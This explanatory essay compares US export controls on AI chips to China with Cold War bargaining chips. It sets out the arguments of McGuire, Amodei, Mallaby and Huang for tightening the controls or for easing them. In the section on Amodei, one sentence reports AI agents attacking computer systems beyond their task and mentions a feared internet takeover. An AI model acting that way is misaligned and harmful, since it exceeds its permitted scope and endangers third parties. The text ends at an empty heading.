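# How AI chip export controls differ from Cold War bargaining chips in US–China diplomacy

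## What a bargaining chip was in the Cold War, and what chip export controls are

In arms control, a bargaining chip is something a state holds or builds partly so that it can give it up in a negotiation. American officials used the term openly by 1970, when the Nixon administration justified a missile defence programme to Congress as something to trade in its talks with the Soviet Union. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of AI chips, the processors that data centres use to train and run AI models, and of the machines that make such chips. Some analysts and officials see these export controls as leverage that Washington could hold, tighten or give up to secure Chinese cooperation on the risks of AI. Others want to keep the controls out of any such bargain. The comparison with the Cold War depends on what bargaining chips achieved then, which historians and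 former officials still dispute, and on what the chip controls restrict.

### How a weapon was supposed to buy a concession

Hayes (1974), in *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race*, an occasional paper from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, described the use of bargaining chips as building up or keeping military forces in order to have something to offer in negotiations. For example, President Richard Nixon and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, refused to withdraw American troops from Europe unilaterally, arguing that the Soviet bloc would then have no reason to negotiate a mutual reduction.

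In Cold War reasoning, a government could use a new weapon as a bargaining chip by funding it and letting its rival watch the budgets, tests and deployment schedule. The rival's planners would expect to be worse off once the weapon was deployed, so they would compare any offer of talks with that future rather than with the present balance. If they could not offset the weapon at low cost, they would be willing to limit their own forces in exchange for stopping it. The first government would accept the deal if those limits added more to its security than the weapon would. For this to work, the rival had to believe that the weapon would be deployed if the talks failed and given up if they succeeded.

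*The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip* (Cooper, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a US defence think tank, starts from the premise that rivals negotiate when it serves their interests. Neither superpower would sign away a lead it expected to keep or lock in a gap it expected to close. Cooper, a former Pentagon arms control official, illustrates this with the two sides' attitudes to a nuclear freeze. In 1967, when the United States was ahead in nuclear forces, President Lyndon Johnson proposed that both countries stop where they were. The Soviet leadership was catching up and refused. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had the larger arsenal and the United States was rearming. Moscow now favoured a freeze, and the Reagan administration opposed it. Cooper grants that this account leaves out domestic politics and much else, but the reversal is hard to explain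 without considering which side expected to gain from continuing the build-up.

The US Pershing II missile is the usual example of a bargaining chip that worked. In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could hit Western Europe from Soviet soil, and NATO had nothing comparable on the continent. In December 1979 the alliance announced that it would station almost 600 American Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe, but only from 1983, which left time to negotiate limits first. President Ronald Reagan offered in November 1981 to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and two older types. Moscow refused, and its negotiators walked out when the first American missiles arrived in late 1983. They returned in 1985. On 8 December 1987 the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which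 banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,750, according to *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* (Woolf, 2020).

### Doubts about the record

Woolf, writing in *Arms Control Today*, does not think the missiles led to the treaty. When NATO announced the deployment, it said it needed new missiles even if Moscow agreed to limit the SS-20, so the Pershing II was never purely a bargaining chip. The Soviets walked out of the talks because of the deployment. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the walkout and the signing, with plans to reform the Soviet Union and a strong wish to cut its arms spending.

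American officials whom Cooper interviewed remember the order of events differently. One, who served on the National Security Council, dated the new Soviet seriousness to early 1985, before Gorbachev took over, when Moscow had seen that it could neither block the missiles nor split NATO. These officials ran the policy and have reason to think well of it, but the dates partly support their account, since the two foreign ministers agreed in January 1985 to reopen talks. The proposals that led to a complete ban, however, came from Gorbachev in 1986 and 1987. Pressure may have brought the Soviet Union back to the talks, while the change of leader decided how much it would concede.

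Woolf's main doubt is about the logic of bargaining chips, which she questions using the example of Safeguard, an American system of interceptor missiles for defending missile silos and bomber bases. Some analysts credit Safeguard with producing the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty because the spending showed how committed Washington was to missile defence. Others credit it because it gave Washington something to trade away. Woolf points out that these explanations conflict. A government committed to a weapon will not trade it away, while eagerness to trade encourages a rival to wait for the program to end without a deal. Soviet leaders had some grounds for waiting. In August 1969 Safeguard survived in the Senate by a single vote, cast by Vice President Spiro Agnew. A year later the administration was telling Congress that it needed the system as a bargaining chip, and Moscow could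 hear that argument too. Soviet leaders may also have wanted limits because missile defence was expensive and technically doubtful for them as well.

Part of the answer is that governments are rarely united about a weapon. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, which examines how the Nixon administration negotiated the ABM Treaty, finds that the treaty's makers and supporters pursued disarmament, stability and military advantage at the same time. If some officials want the weapon and others want the treaty, the rival cannot be sure who will win, and it may still be worth making concessions to remove the threat. But such a threat is weaker than the textbook bargaining chip, and it depends on a domestic argument that the negotiators do not control.

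Woolf and Cooper differ on whether the MX, a heavy missile of the 1980s, worked as a bargaining chip. Its supporters presented it to a sceptical Congress partly as a way to win cuts in Soviet heavy missiles. Woolf finds no evidence that the Reagan administration ever planned to cancel it, and notes that the limits in the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) did not restrain the programme. Cooper counts the MX as a success because, after START, Washington curtailed its production and cancelled the planned rail-mobile version. Both writers concede that cause and effect are hard to establish.

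### From bargaining chips to arms races

Writing two years after the ABM Treaty, Hayes was more concerned with the weapons that nobody traded. He argued that a competent opponent will concede nothing for a weapon its owner plainly does not want, so the owner has to fund it steadily, test it and argue in public that the country needs it. As the spending accumulates, officers and contractors attach their careers to the programme, and part of the public comes to believe the case for it. By the time a deal is possible, the weapon has too many defenders at home for its owner to trade it away.

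Hayes's example is MIRV, the technology for putting several independently aimed warheads on one missile. The American programme moved into testing and deployment while the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks were still under way. After the tests, the Soviet Union would not accept a ban. The agreements relied on satellites and other remote monitoring, which could detect a test but could not show how many warheads a deployed missile carried. An opportunity to ban MIRV passed, and Hayes thought the technology had become a major obstacle to further limits.

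The other side also starts programmes it might otherwise have done without, because it needs bargaining chips of its own to cancel out its opponent's. Hayes accepted that trades of this kind could succeed. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1922, the United States gave up a huge shipbuilding programme in return for restraint by other navies, although Congress was unlikely to have paid for most of the ships. He thought the trap came from combining bargaining chips with an insistence on equal forces. Under that rule, neither side can trade a real programme for a doubtful one without falling behind, so the negotiators cancel each other's bargaining chips and leave the existing arsenals intact.

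Hayes instead recommended announcing a modest unilateral cut and publicly challenging the rival to match it. Half a century later, Cooper objects to this sequence in a proposal by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. The group wanted Washington to forgo new tactical nuclear weapons, withdraw those it keeps in Europe, and then negotiate limits with Moscow. Cooper regards the withdrawal as a concession to offer during the talks. He argues that once Washington has made it, Moscow has no reason to give anything in return, especially when it has at least ten times as many such weapons.

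His alternative is to revive NATO's 1979 "dual-track" approach of building up weapons while offering talks. He proposed that the United States add 25 to 50 warheads to its existing long-range missiles when the New START treaty with Russia expired in February 2026, and study the cost of several new systems. At the same time, it would offer Russia and China a treaty with equal limits for all three, at or below current American levels. Cooper argues that the build-up has to stay small because its purpose is to persuade the rivals that the race will end in a draw, and a bid for superiority would all but rule out an agreement. Besides the Cold War cases, his evidence is the more than a decade in which Washington held its forces level and asked for talks while Russia and China kept building. Restraint did not persuade them to negotiate, but whether a build-up would have done so is a guess.

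### Who writes the chip controls, and how a licence works

An export control is a legal rule that prohibits sending a product or technology to certain countries or buyers without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules for AI chips. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows it to put a rule into force without first asking for public comment. Other parts of the government can draft the rules instead. In a press release of 15 November, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS attributed its newest rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations remarked on never having seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote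 access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

A licence is permission for a particular export. The seller applies, describing the goods and the buyer, and BIS decides together with other agencies. The outcome depends largely on the standard they apply. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse the licence unless the applicant can overcome that presumption, and few sellers bother to apply. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts.

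The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule of 15 January, moved exports to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review. It attached a long list of conditions. The seller must certify, among other things, that:

- the exports will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve one;
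- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers;
- the buyer will screen whoever uses the chips remotely, and keep out users whom US rules bar;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from each shipment before it leaves.

BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

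Performance thresholds determine which standard applies to a chip. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs roughly 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The January rule allows case-by-case review if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and exchanges data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The second limit matters because a fast processor is less useful for running large models if data reaches it slowly. Chips above either limit, such as Nvidia's B200 from the newer Blackwell line, remain under the presumption of denial.

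Any threshold gives manufacturers a reason to design a product that falls just short of it, and Nvidia did so for the Chinese market after the first controls of October 2022. A year later BIS changed the parameters. It also began to require notice of exports of some chips that perform just below the threshold, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

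### What the controls cover

The October 2022 rules centred on AI chips, and BIS has widened the restriction since. Since November 2023, the licence requirement has depended on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. A seller needs a licence to supply a company whose parent is in China, even if the chips are for a data centre in a third country. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that BIS has since confirmed this. The US government also claims jurisdiction over many chips made abroad with American technology. Without that claim, the controls would miss most of the market, because Nvidia has its AI chips made in Taiwan.

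The October 2022 rules also restricted chipmaking tools. A country that can no longer buy the best chips has a strong reason to make them, and BIS aimed to limit China's ability to buy or make them. Companies in the Netherlands and Japan make many of these tools, so an American rule alone cannot cut off the supply.

The last controls to be added were on remote access, where a Chinese company rents AI chips in a data centre abroad instead of importing them. The rule of November 2026 requires a licence when the amount is large. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million at one data centre or a linked group of them. That is equivalent to about 760 H200s, a small cluster by the standards of companies that train leading models.

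US controls on AI chips have generally tightened since 2022, with several reversals. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, with countries sorted into tiers. Four months later, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster records its formal repeal in November 2026. Washington also opened a route for H200 exports in January 2026 and tightened the rules on rented computing power that November. An observer in Beijing would have struggled to say which Chinese action, if any, could have caused either change.

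### The meetings on AI, and a control that Washington did trade

Talks between the two governments on AI itself have been few, and their results modest.

- Geneva, May 2024: officials held the first intergovernmental talks on AI risk, at which the Chinese side also objected to American technology restrictions. They issued no joint statement.
- Beijing, May 2026: President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in the Chinese capital. The formal arrangements on AI came at their next summit.
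- Washington, September 2026: both governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as reported in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
- Shenzhen, November 2026: the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is the account that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave to CNBC, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

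The dialogue's name comes from the Washington summit, where the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House statement in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). American officials have since shortened the term to "SI".

The United States has traded an export control to China, but in a different negotiation. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they owned at least half of. The rule was barely six weeks old when the United States suspended it for a year, until 9 November 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that autumn. In exchange, China agreed to suspend the rare earth controls it had announced in October 2025 and to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite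 to American users, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion*.

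## The case for tightening controls first and negotiating later

After Busan, Washington suspended an export control in return for access to rare earths. Some analysts, officials and AI executives oppose a similar trade over AI chips, at least for now. They want the United States to tighten the controls, let its lead in AI grow, and then negotiate over AI risk from that stronger position.

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, has set out the argument step by step. He was the State Department's lead expert on US–Russia arms control policy during the first Trump administration. He later worked on China and technology at President Joe Biden's National Security Council while the government was building up the chip controls, so he is defending a policy he helped make.

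### Why Beijing would refuse limits today

Shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States than about AI safety. He accepts that the two countries share an interest in safety, since a terrorist group that used an AI model to build a biological weapon would threaten both. He put China about eight months behind at the time, a gap Beijing believes it can close. A government in that position has little reason to accept limits that would slow it down. It may still want talks if it can use them to get American technology.

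McGuire cites as evidence the 2024 Geneva meeting, where, by his account, Washington sent technical experts to discuss shared risks and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He adds that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Unlike China's leaders, American and Soviet leaders had come close to nuclear war, in the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. The experience changed how they saw arms control, and the next year they signed the Hotline Agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

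McGuire allows for one exception, the two governments' 2024 agreement that a human would always make any decision to use nuclear weapons. He doubted that they would give up the advantages of AI in any other military field. By Treasury Secretary Bessent's account, the promise that Trump and Xi later made in Shenzhen covered every military decision that uses AI, so McGuire may have been too pessimistic about what Beijing would agree to say. But that promise does nothing to slow China's AI development, and he expects Beijing to refuse limits that would.

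### McGuire's three options

McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's attitude, and rejects two of them. One is for Washington to loosen the controls, let China catch up, and then hope that it honours an agreement and does not turn its new systems against the United States. He considers this a gamble on Chinese goodwill. The other is to leave things as they are and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. He objects that this relies on a disaster terrible enough to change minds in Beijing.

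McGuire prefers "maximum pressure", which means closing every gap in the controls to make the American lead in AI as large as possible. Chinese companies still buy American AI chips, smuggle them in, rent them abroad and make their own with American chipmaking tools. If Washington stopped all of this, he estimates, the lead could grow from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. China would then be far behind and would see American AI as a serious threat to its security. Beijing would value even modest limits on American systems and would accept limits of its own to get them. It would also be more likely to keep its word, because it would fear that the United States, with better AI, would catch it cheating and retaliate.

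Talks could continue in the meantime, but only about safety, not export controls. According to the news site Domino Theory, McGuire told Politico that a larger lead would let the United States work out the AI regulations it thinks best and then push China to adopt them.

The forecast of a lead of eighteen to twenty-four months is central to this plan, but McGuire does not show how he arrived at it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' podcast debate *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby argued that a lead of three to six months matters little, because putting a model to work in a company or an army can take longer than that. McGuire replied that faster deployment could not make up for a lead of eighteen to twenty-four months. He also acknowledged that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, makes the gap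 harder to widen, because Chinese developers gain more from copying American models as those models improve. He took this as a reason to tighten the rest of the rules as well.

Enforcement is another weak point. McGuire writes that any agreement today would be impossible to verify. He expects superior American AI to solve the problem later, but does not explain how it would find, for example, a training run in a hidden data centre. It is also unclear how the United States would punish a violation. Under maximum pressure it would already be withholding its chips, so it could not threaten to cut them off.

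### Amodei's plan to slow down within the lead

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, supports much the same controls, but he starts from the danger of AI itself. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast the most capable systems improve so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and he cited an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. In his view, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

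His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every leading AI company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

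Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over China, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical response to his essay. If they slowed by more, Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei thinks those projects would take risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could then dominate democracies militarily. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he therefore wanted Washington to deny China advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools, and to act against smuggling and remote access.

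McGuire's figures show why the controls matter so much to this plan. An eight-month lead is too short for the year or two that Amodei wants, while a lead of eighteen to twenty-four months would roughly cover it. Selling chips to China would shorten the lead, unless China also agreed to slow down and others could verify that it had.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) restated the third step as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the new hotline for AI incidents and, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, backed three bills in Congress: the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts. In the November essay, Amodei still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. In December he said he would support a pause if it came with a verifiable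 global freeze that included China, according to Betz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

Amodei and McGuire want the same controls but would use the US lead over China differently. McGuire wants the lead to grow until Beijing stops believing it can catch up. Amodei would use part of it to develop AI more cautiously, and each month used that way brings China a month closer. The two plans are compatible only if the controls slow China more than this caution slows the United States.

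### The Anthropic memo and Bessent's remark

Anthropic made its case in a May 2026 policy memo, *2028*, which describes two possible futures. In one, Washington closes the gaps in the controls and curbs distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, it does not, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic says it supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and that such talks have the best prospects when the United States has a large advantage.

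One of Anthropic's arguments for tightening controls is that a close race would pressure companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly, and would make governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic adds that safety practice is already weaker in China. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results from safety evaluations. A long lead over China would ease the pressure from Chinese competition, but American companies also race each other, which is why Amodei's plan has a second step.

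The memo says that a large lead would give Washington "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance and trade. It does not say what Washington would offer in return. Anthropic has long put chips at the centre of its China policy. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to AI chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The company competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially if they fell behind.

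Bessent made a similar point to CNBC during the Beijing summit. He doubted that the two countries would be having the same discussions if China "were this far ahead of us", as quoted by Domino Theory. He did not say how much of the lead came from export controls, and his administration had opened the way for H200 sales four months earlier. His remark may explain why Washington felt able to talk. It explains less about why Beijing did, because the Chinese government had long wanted a dialogue on AI safety, according to McGuire. The lead might still affect what Beijing is willing to concede in that dialogue.

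### What this view takes from the Cold War

Like NATO's dual-track decision of 1979, this approach combines building up strength with offering to negotiate. It also shares Cooper's premise that a country will not agree to freeze a gap it expects to close, just as the Soviet Union refused to in 1967.

But NATO was willing from the start to negotiate limits on its planned missiles, and Reagan later offered to cancel them. McGuire would keep the chip controls out of the talks, and he names no conditions for lifting them. Under his plan, the United States would eventually give up some of its freedom to develop AI, so the bargaining chip is America's own AI systems. The controls protect their value in negotiations by making it hard for China to match them.

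The plan also goes against Cooper's advice to keep a build-up small, because it aims at the kind of superiority he thought would prevent an agreement. Salib (2026) raises the same difficulty about pacing in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, arguing that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently second. Salib also favours pressure, but as a threat to bring about a mutual deal.

The early Cold War is a discouraging precedent for this plan. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. McGuire could answer that Moscow correctly expected to catch up. But his plan requires Beijing to stop expecting to catch up, and a two-year lead might not be enough to bring that about.

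### Objections from critics and from Beijing

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, doubts that safety talks would survive the pressure. According to Domino Theory, he wrote that Anthropic had not explained how deeper engagement could withstand "sharper competitive denial". In his view, a strategy that publicly attributes Chinese progress to theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition makes technical dialogue harder.

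In the debate with Mallaby, McGuire answered with an example from his old field. He recalled that the United States had cooperated quietly with the Russians on permissive action links, the coded locks that stop a thief or a rogue officer from arming a nuclear weapon. The two sides were bitter rivals, but each wanted the other's weapons to be secure. The AI incident channel gives him some support, because Washington and Beijing agreed on it in September 2026 with the chip controls still in force. However, Triolo's worry is about specialists discussing the weaknesses of their own systems, which a hotline between governments does not require.

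Beijing reacted sharply to Amodei's September essay, which appeared shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. The Foreign Ministry dismissed his warning about Chinese AI as "fearmongering", according to Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony", in remarks carried by the state-run Global Times. Stan summarized the response as calling the plan a Cold War script. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted in the same coverage, said Amodei calls for restrictions to slow China down while accepting that pacing will eventually need its cooperation.

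Amodei denies that he wants an AI Cold War, although *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) notes that he told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China". His plan does offer an answer to Xiang. If cooperation with China never comes or can't be verified, the controls still give American companies some room to slow down. That is a reason for Washington to keep the controls, but it doesn't give Beijing a reason to cooperate while they last.

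A large American lead could also frighten Beijing into hostile action instead of talks. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. McGuire's plan depends on Beijing seeing American AI as a profound security risk, but he does not discuss how Beijing might respond other than by negotiating.

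## The case for easing controls, as payment or to keep China dependent

McGuire and Amodei want to tighten the chip controls before bargaining with China. Others want to ease them, for different reasons. Mallaby would ease them in exchange for an agreement on AI safety. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, and several Trump administration officials have argued for selling chips to China without one, so that Chinese developers keep relying on American products. Washington could then threaten to stop the sales.

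### Relief as payment for a safety agreement

In January 2023, Mallaby supported the controls in a Washington Post essay, thinking they might keep China from building the most advanced AI. By 2026 Chinese companies had built strong models anyway, and Mallaby had spent eight days in China promoting a book about the founder of Google DeepMind. In a May 2026 interview with The Wire China, *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously*, he recalled about 30 conversations on AI during that trip. He was surprised that people kept raising safety before he did, because friends from the Biden administration had led him to expect indifference. His Chinese translator cautioned that only an elite was having this conversation and that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but speed. These conversations are thin evidence of what Beijing would sign, but Mallaby uses them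 only to argue that Washington is wrong to assume talks are hopeless.

In his debate with McGuire on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Mallaby made three objections to the controls. First, they are hard to enforce, because Chinese companies can smuggle or rent chips. Second, many of their supporters in Silicon Valley assumed that whoever first built self-improving AI would win outright, an idea he now considers far too simple. Third, he argued that the United States faced two dangers in 2022, a China with powerful AI and the spread of powerful AI to terrorists and rogue states. By treating China as the enemy, it lost the partner it needed to stop the spread. McGuire answered that the Biden team had considered a partnership and rejected it. They thought managing AI jointly with China would be much riskier than holding a large lead, and they did not expect Beijing to cooperate in good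 faith.

Mallaby takes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as his precedent. The superpowers deterred each other with their own arsenals and still worked together to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. He wants both governments to review AI models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and to stop companies from releasing powerful models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Users can strip the safeguards from such a model, and its developer cannot switch it off. He thinks other countries would have to go along because none of them can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, objected that an unacceptable use of AI is much harder to define in a treaty than a nuclear weapon.

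Mallaby would consider loosening the controls if that were the "sweetener" that secured an agreement, but he would not lift them unilaterally. He told The Wire China that the controls were "an act of aggression", since they deny China chips, chipmaking tools and advice from Americans, and that they cannot help the dialogue. He thinks Washington would lose little by loosening them, because they have left China only about six months behind. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, he suggested that a China with somewhat more powerful AI might be stabilizing. The academics Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have also proposed exchanging chips for cooperation.

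Mallaby's low opinion of the controls creates a problem for his offer, because if they barely slow China, Beijing has little reason to make concessions to have them removed. The trade can still work if Beijing values relief more than Washington values the controls. The United States made such a trade at the Washington Naval Conference, giving up ships it would probably not have built. Complaints from the leaders of Chinese AI companies that they are short of computing power are some evidence of such a difference. But MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributed the absence of chip controls from the May summit partly to Beijing feeling less urgency about getting relief.

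Washington would also be foolish to ease chip controls in exchange for restraint that China would exercise anyway. Mallaby expects Chinese companies to keep their most dangerous models off the open internet in China, because Beijing will not want criminals using them against Chinese networks. Asked whether this made an agreement unnecessary, he replied that Beijing might restrict a model at home but still let companies export it with open weights, since it could benefit from trouble in Western computer systems. If so, a commitment covering exports would be the part of an agreement worth negotiating for.

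### Keeping Chinese developers on American chips

Huang's argument begins with software. Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, a programming platform that the company has refined for nearly two decades. Developers who have learned CUDA and built their code on it would find it expensive to switch to another maker's chips. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang said that half the world's AI developers are in China and that the United States should not give them up. Without Nvidia, he argued, they would write for chips from its Chinese rival, Huawei. Because China also produces many of the leading open models, developers in India or the Middle East would then find that those models ran best on Huawei's hardware. Huang said the controls had already accelerated China's chip industry.

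Officials have made a related argument about Huawei's revenue. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast episode on the H20, distinguishes keeping Chinese developers on CUDA from depriving Chinese chipmakers of customers. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, mostly relied on the second argument. When the administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales in July 2025, he said this would make it harder for Huawei to gain global market share (Bloomberg Law, *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs*, 2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC the same day that he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning its chips and the software that runs on them. He added that China would get only America's fourth-best chips (Rabello, *Lutnick*, 2025).

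Nvidia stands to gain a great deal if Washington accepts this reasoning. Huang has valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. In October 2025 he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, according to Fortune (2025). Licensed H200 sales did little to restore it, making up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

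His lobbying has also come under scrutiny since November 2026, when he resigned over an affair with a woman reportedly linked to Chinese intelligence. He returned 11 days later at Trump's request. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he told two House committees again on 1 December that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry.

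Huang counts chip sales as a benefit to the United States, whatever China does with the chips. Patel challenged him with the example of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic had held back its public release so that companies could fix their software first. Patel argued that American companies had this head start because they had more computing power, and that chip sales would help a Chinese company build such a model sooner. Huang replied that China already had enough computing power to train one. He wanted American and Chinese researchers to agree on what not to use AI for, but he did not suggest making chip sales conditional on an agreement.

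### The threat to stop selling later

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note, describes the case for selling as a bet that China's dependence will give Washington strategic leverage. For this to work, Chinese companies would have to fill their data centres with American chips and write their software for them, while Huawei lost customers and fell behind. If Beijing later broke a promise or started a crisis, Washington could threaten to halt sales, and China would face years of disruption while it rebuilt on weaker hardware. Huang does not ask Washington to make this threat, which would probably make it harder for him to find customers.

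A halt in sales would not affect the chips already in China. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compares AI chips to generators, because a generator's manufacturer cannot control what it powers once the buyer has it. McGuire estimated that an export cut-off would take a few years to have its effect. By contrast, an American cloud company can immediately disconnect a customer who rents computing power, provided it knows who the customer is. Just Security therefore recommends renting computing power to China over selling it chips.

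Rhodium modelled a deal-making policy that steers Chinese companies towards American cloud providers. Washington could cut off their access to computing power faster, but it would give up much of its lead. The compute gap, meaning US computing power divided by the amount available to Chinese firms, would fall from 7x in 2027 to between 3x and 5x by 2030, depending on how many chips China can make itself. Under strict controls, the 2030 gap would be between 5x and 17x.

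It is also unclear how hard it is for users to leave CUDA. Patel pointed out that China bought Teslas and iPhones for years and still built its own electric cars and smartphones. Huang answered that a driver can change brands in a day, whereas moving a computing ecosystem takes an enormous amount of time and energy. Yet Anthropic moved most of its computing from Nvidia's chips to Amazon's and Google's, and Google DeepMind now trains its Gemini models on Google's own. Just Security argues that if these American companies could switch without any political pressure, Chinese companies under such pressure probably can too. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, was already adapting its models to run on Chinese chips while it trained them on American ones.

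But the greatest obstacle is that Beijing can see what Washington is doing, since Lutnick described the plan on television. Five months later, after Trump had approved the H200 for China, Sacks said that Beijing had "figured that out" and was turning the chip away because it wanted "semiconductor independence", according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. Asked whether China's military would use Nvidia's chips, Huang answered that it could not rely on them because the supply "could be limited at any time", as quoted in The Nightly's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang brushes off US fears*. Any Chinese company or ministry that expects a cut-off has the same reason to avoid depending on Nvidia. The threat of a cut-off therefore works best on buyers who have not anticipated it or who need the chips badly enough to take the risk.

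Huang's argument that chip sales are safe further weakens the threat to withhold them. In May 2026 he said China had all the chips it needed, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. If that is true, selling China more chips does little harm, but China also loses little if it can't buy them.

The United States tried a cut-off like this during the Cold War. The Soviet Union relied on imported grain, much of it American, and in January 1980 President Jimmy Carter stopped most American sales in response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Moscow bought more from Argentina and other exporters and kept its troops in Afghanistan. Reagan lifted the embargo in 1981, as he had promised American farmers. China could not replace Nvidia's chips with other foreign ones so easily, so the effect of a chip cut-off would depend largely on how good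 Huawei's products had become by then.

### Why a government cannot easily do both

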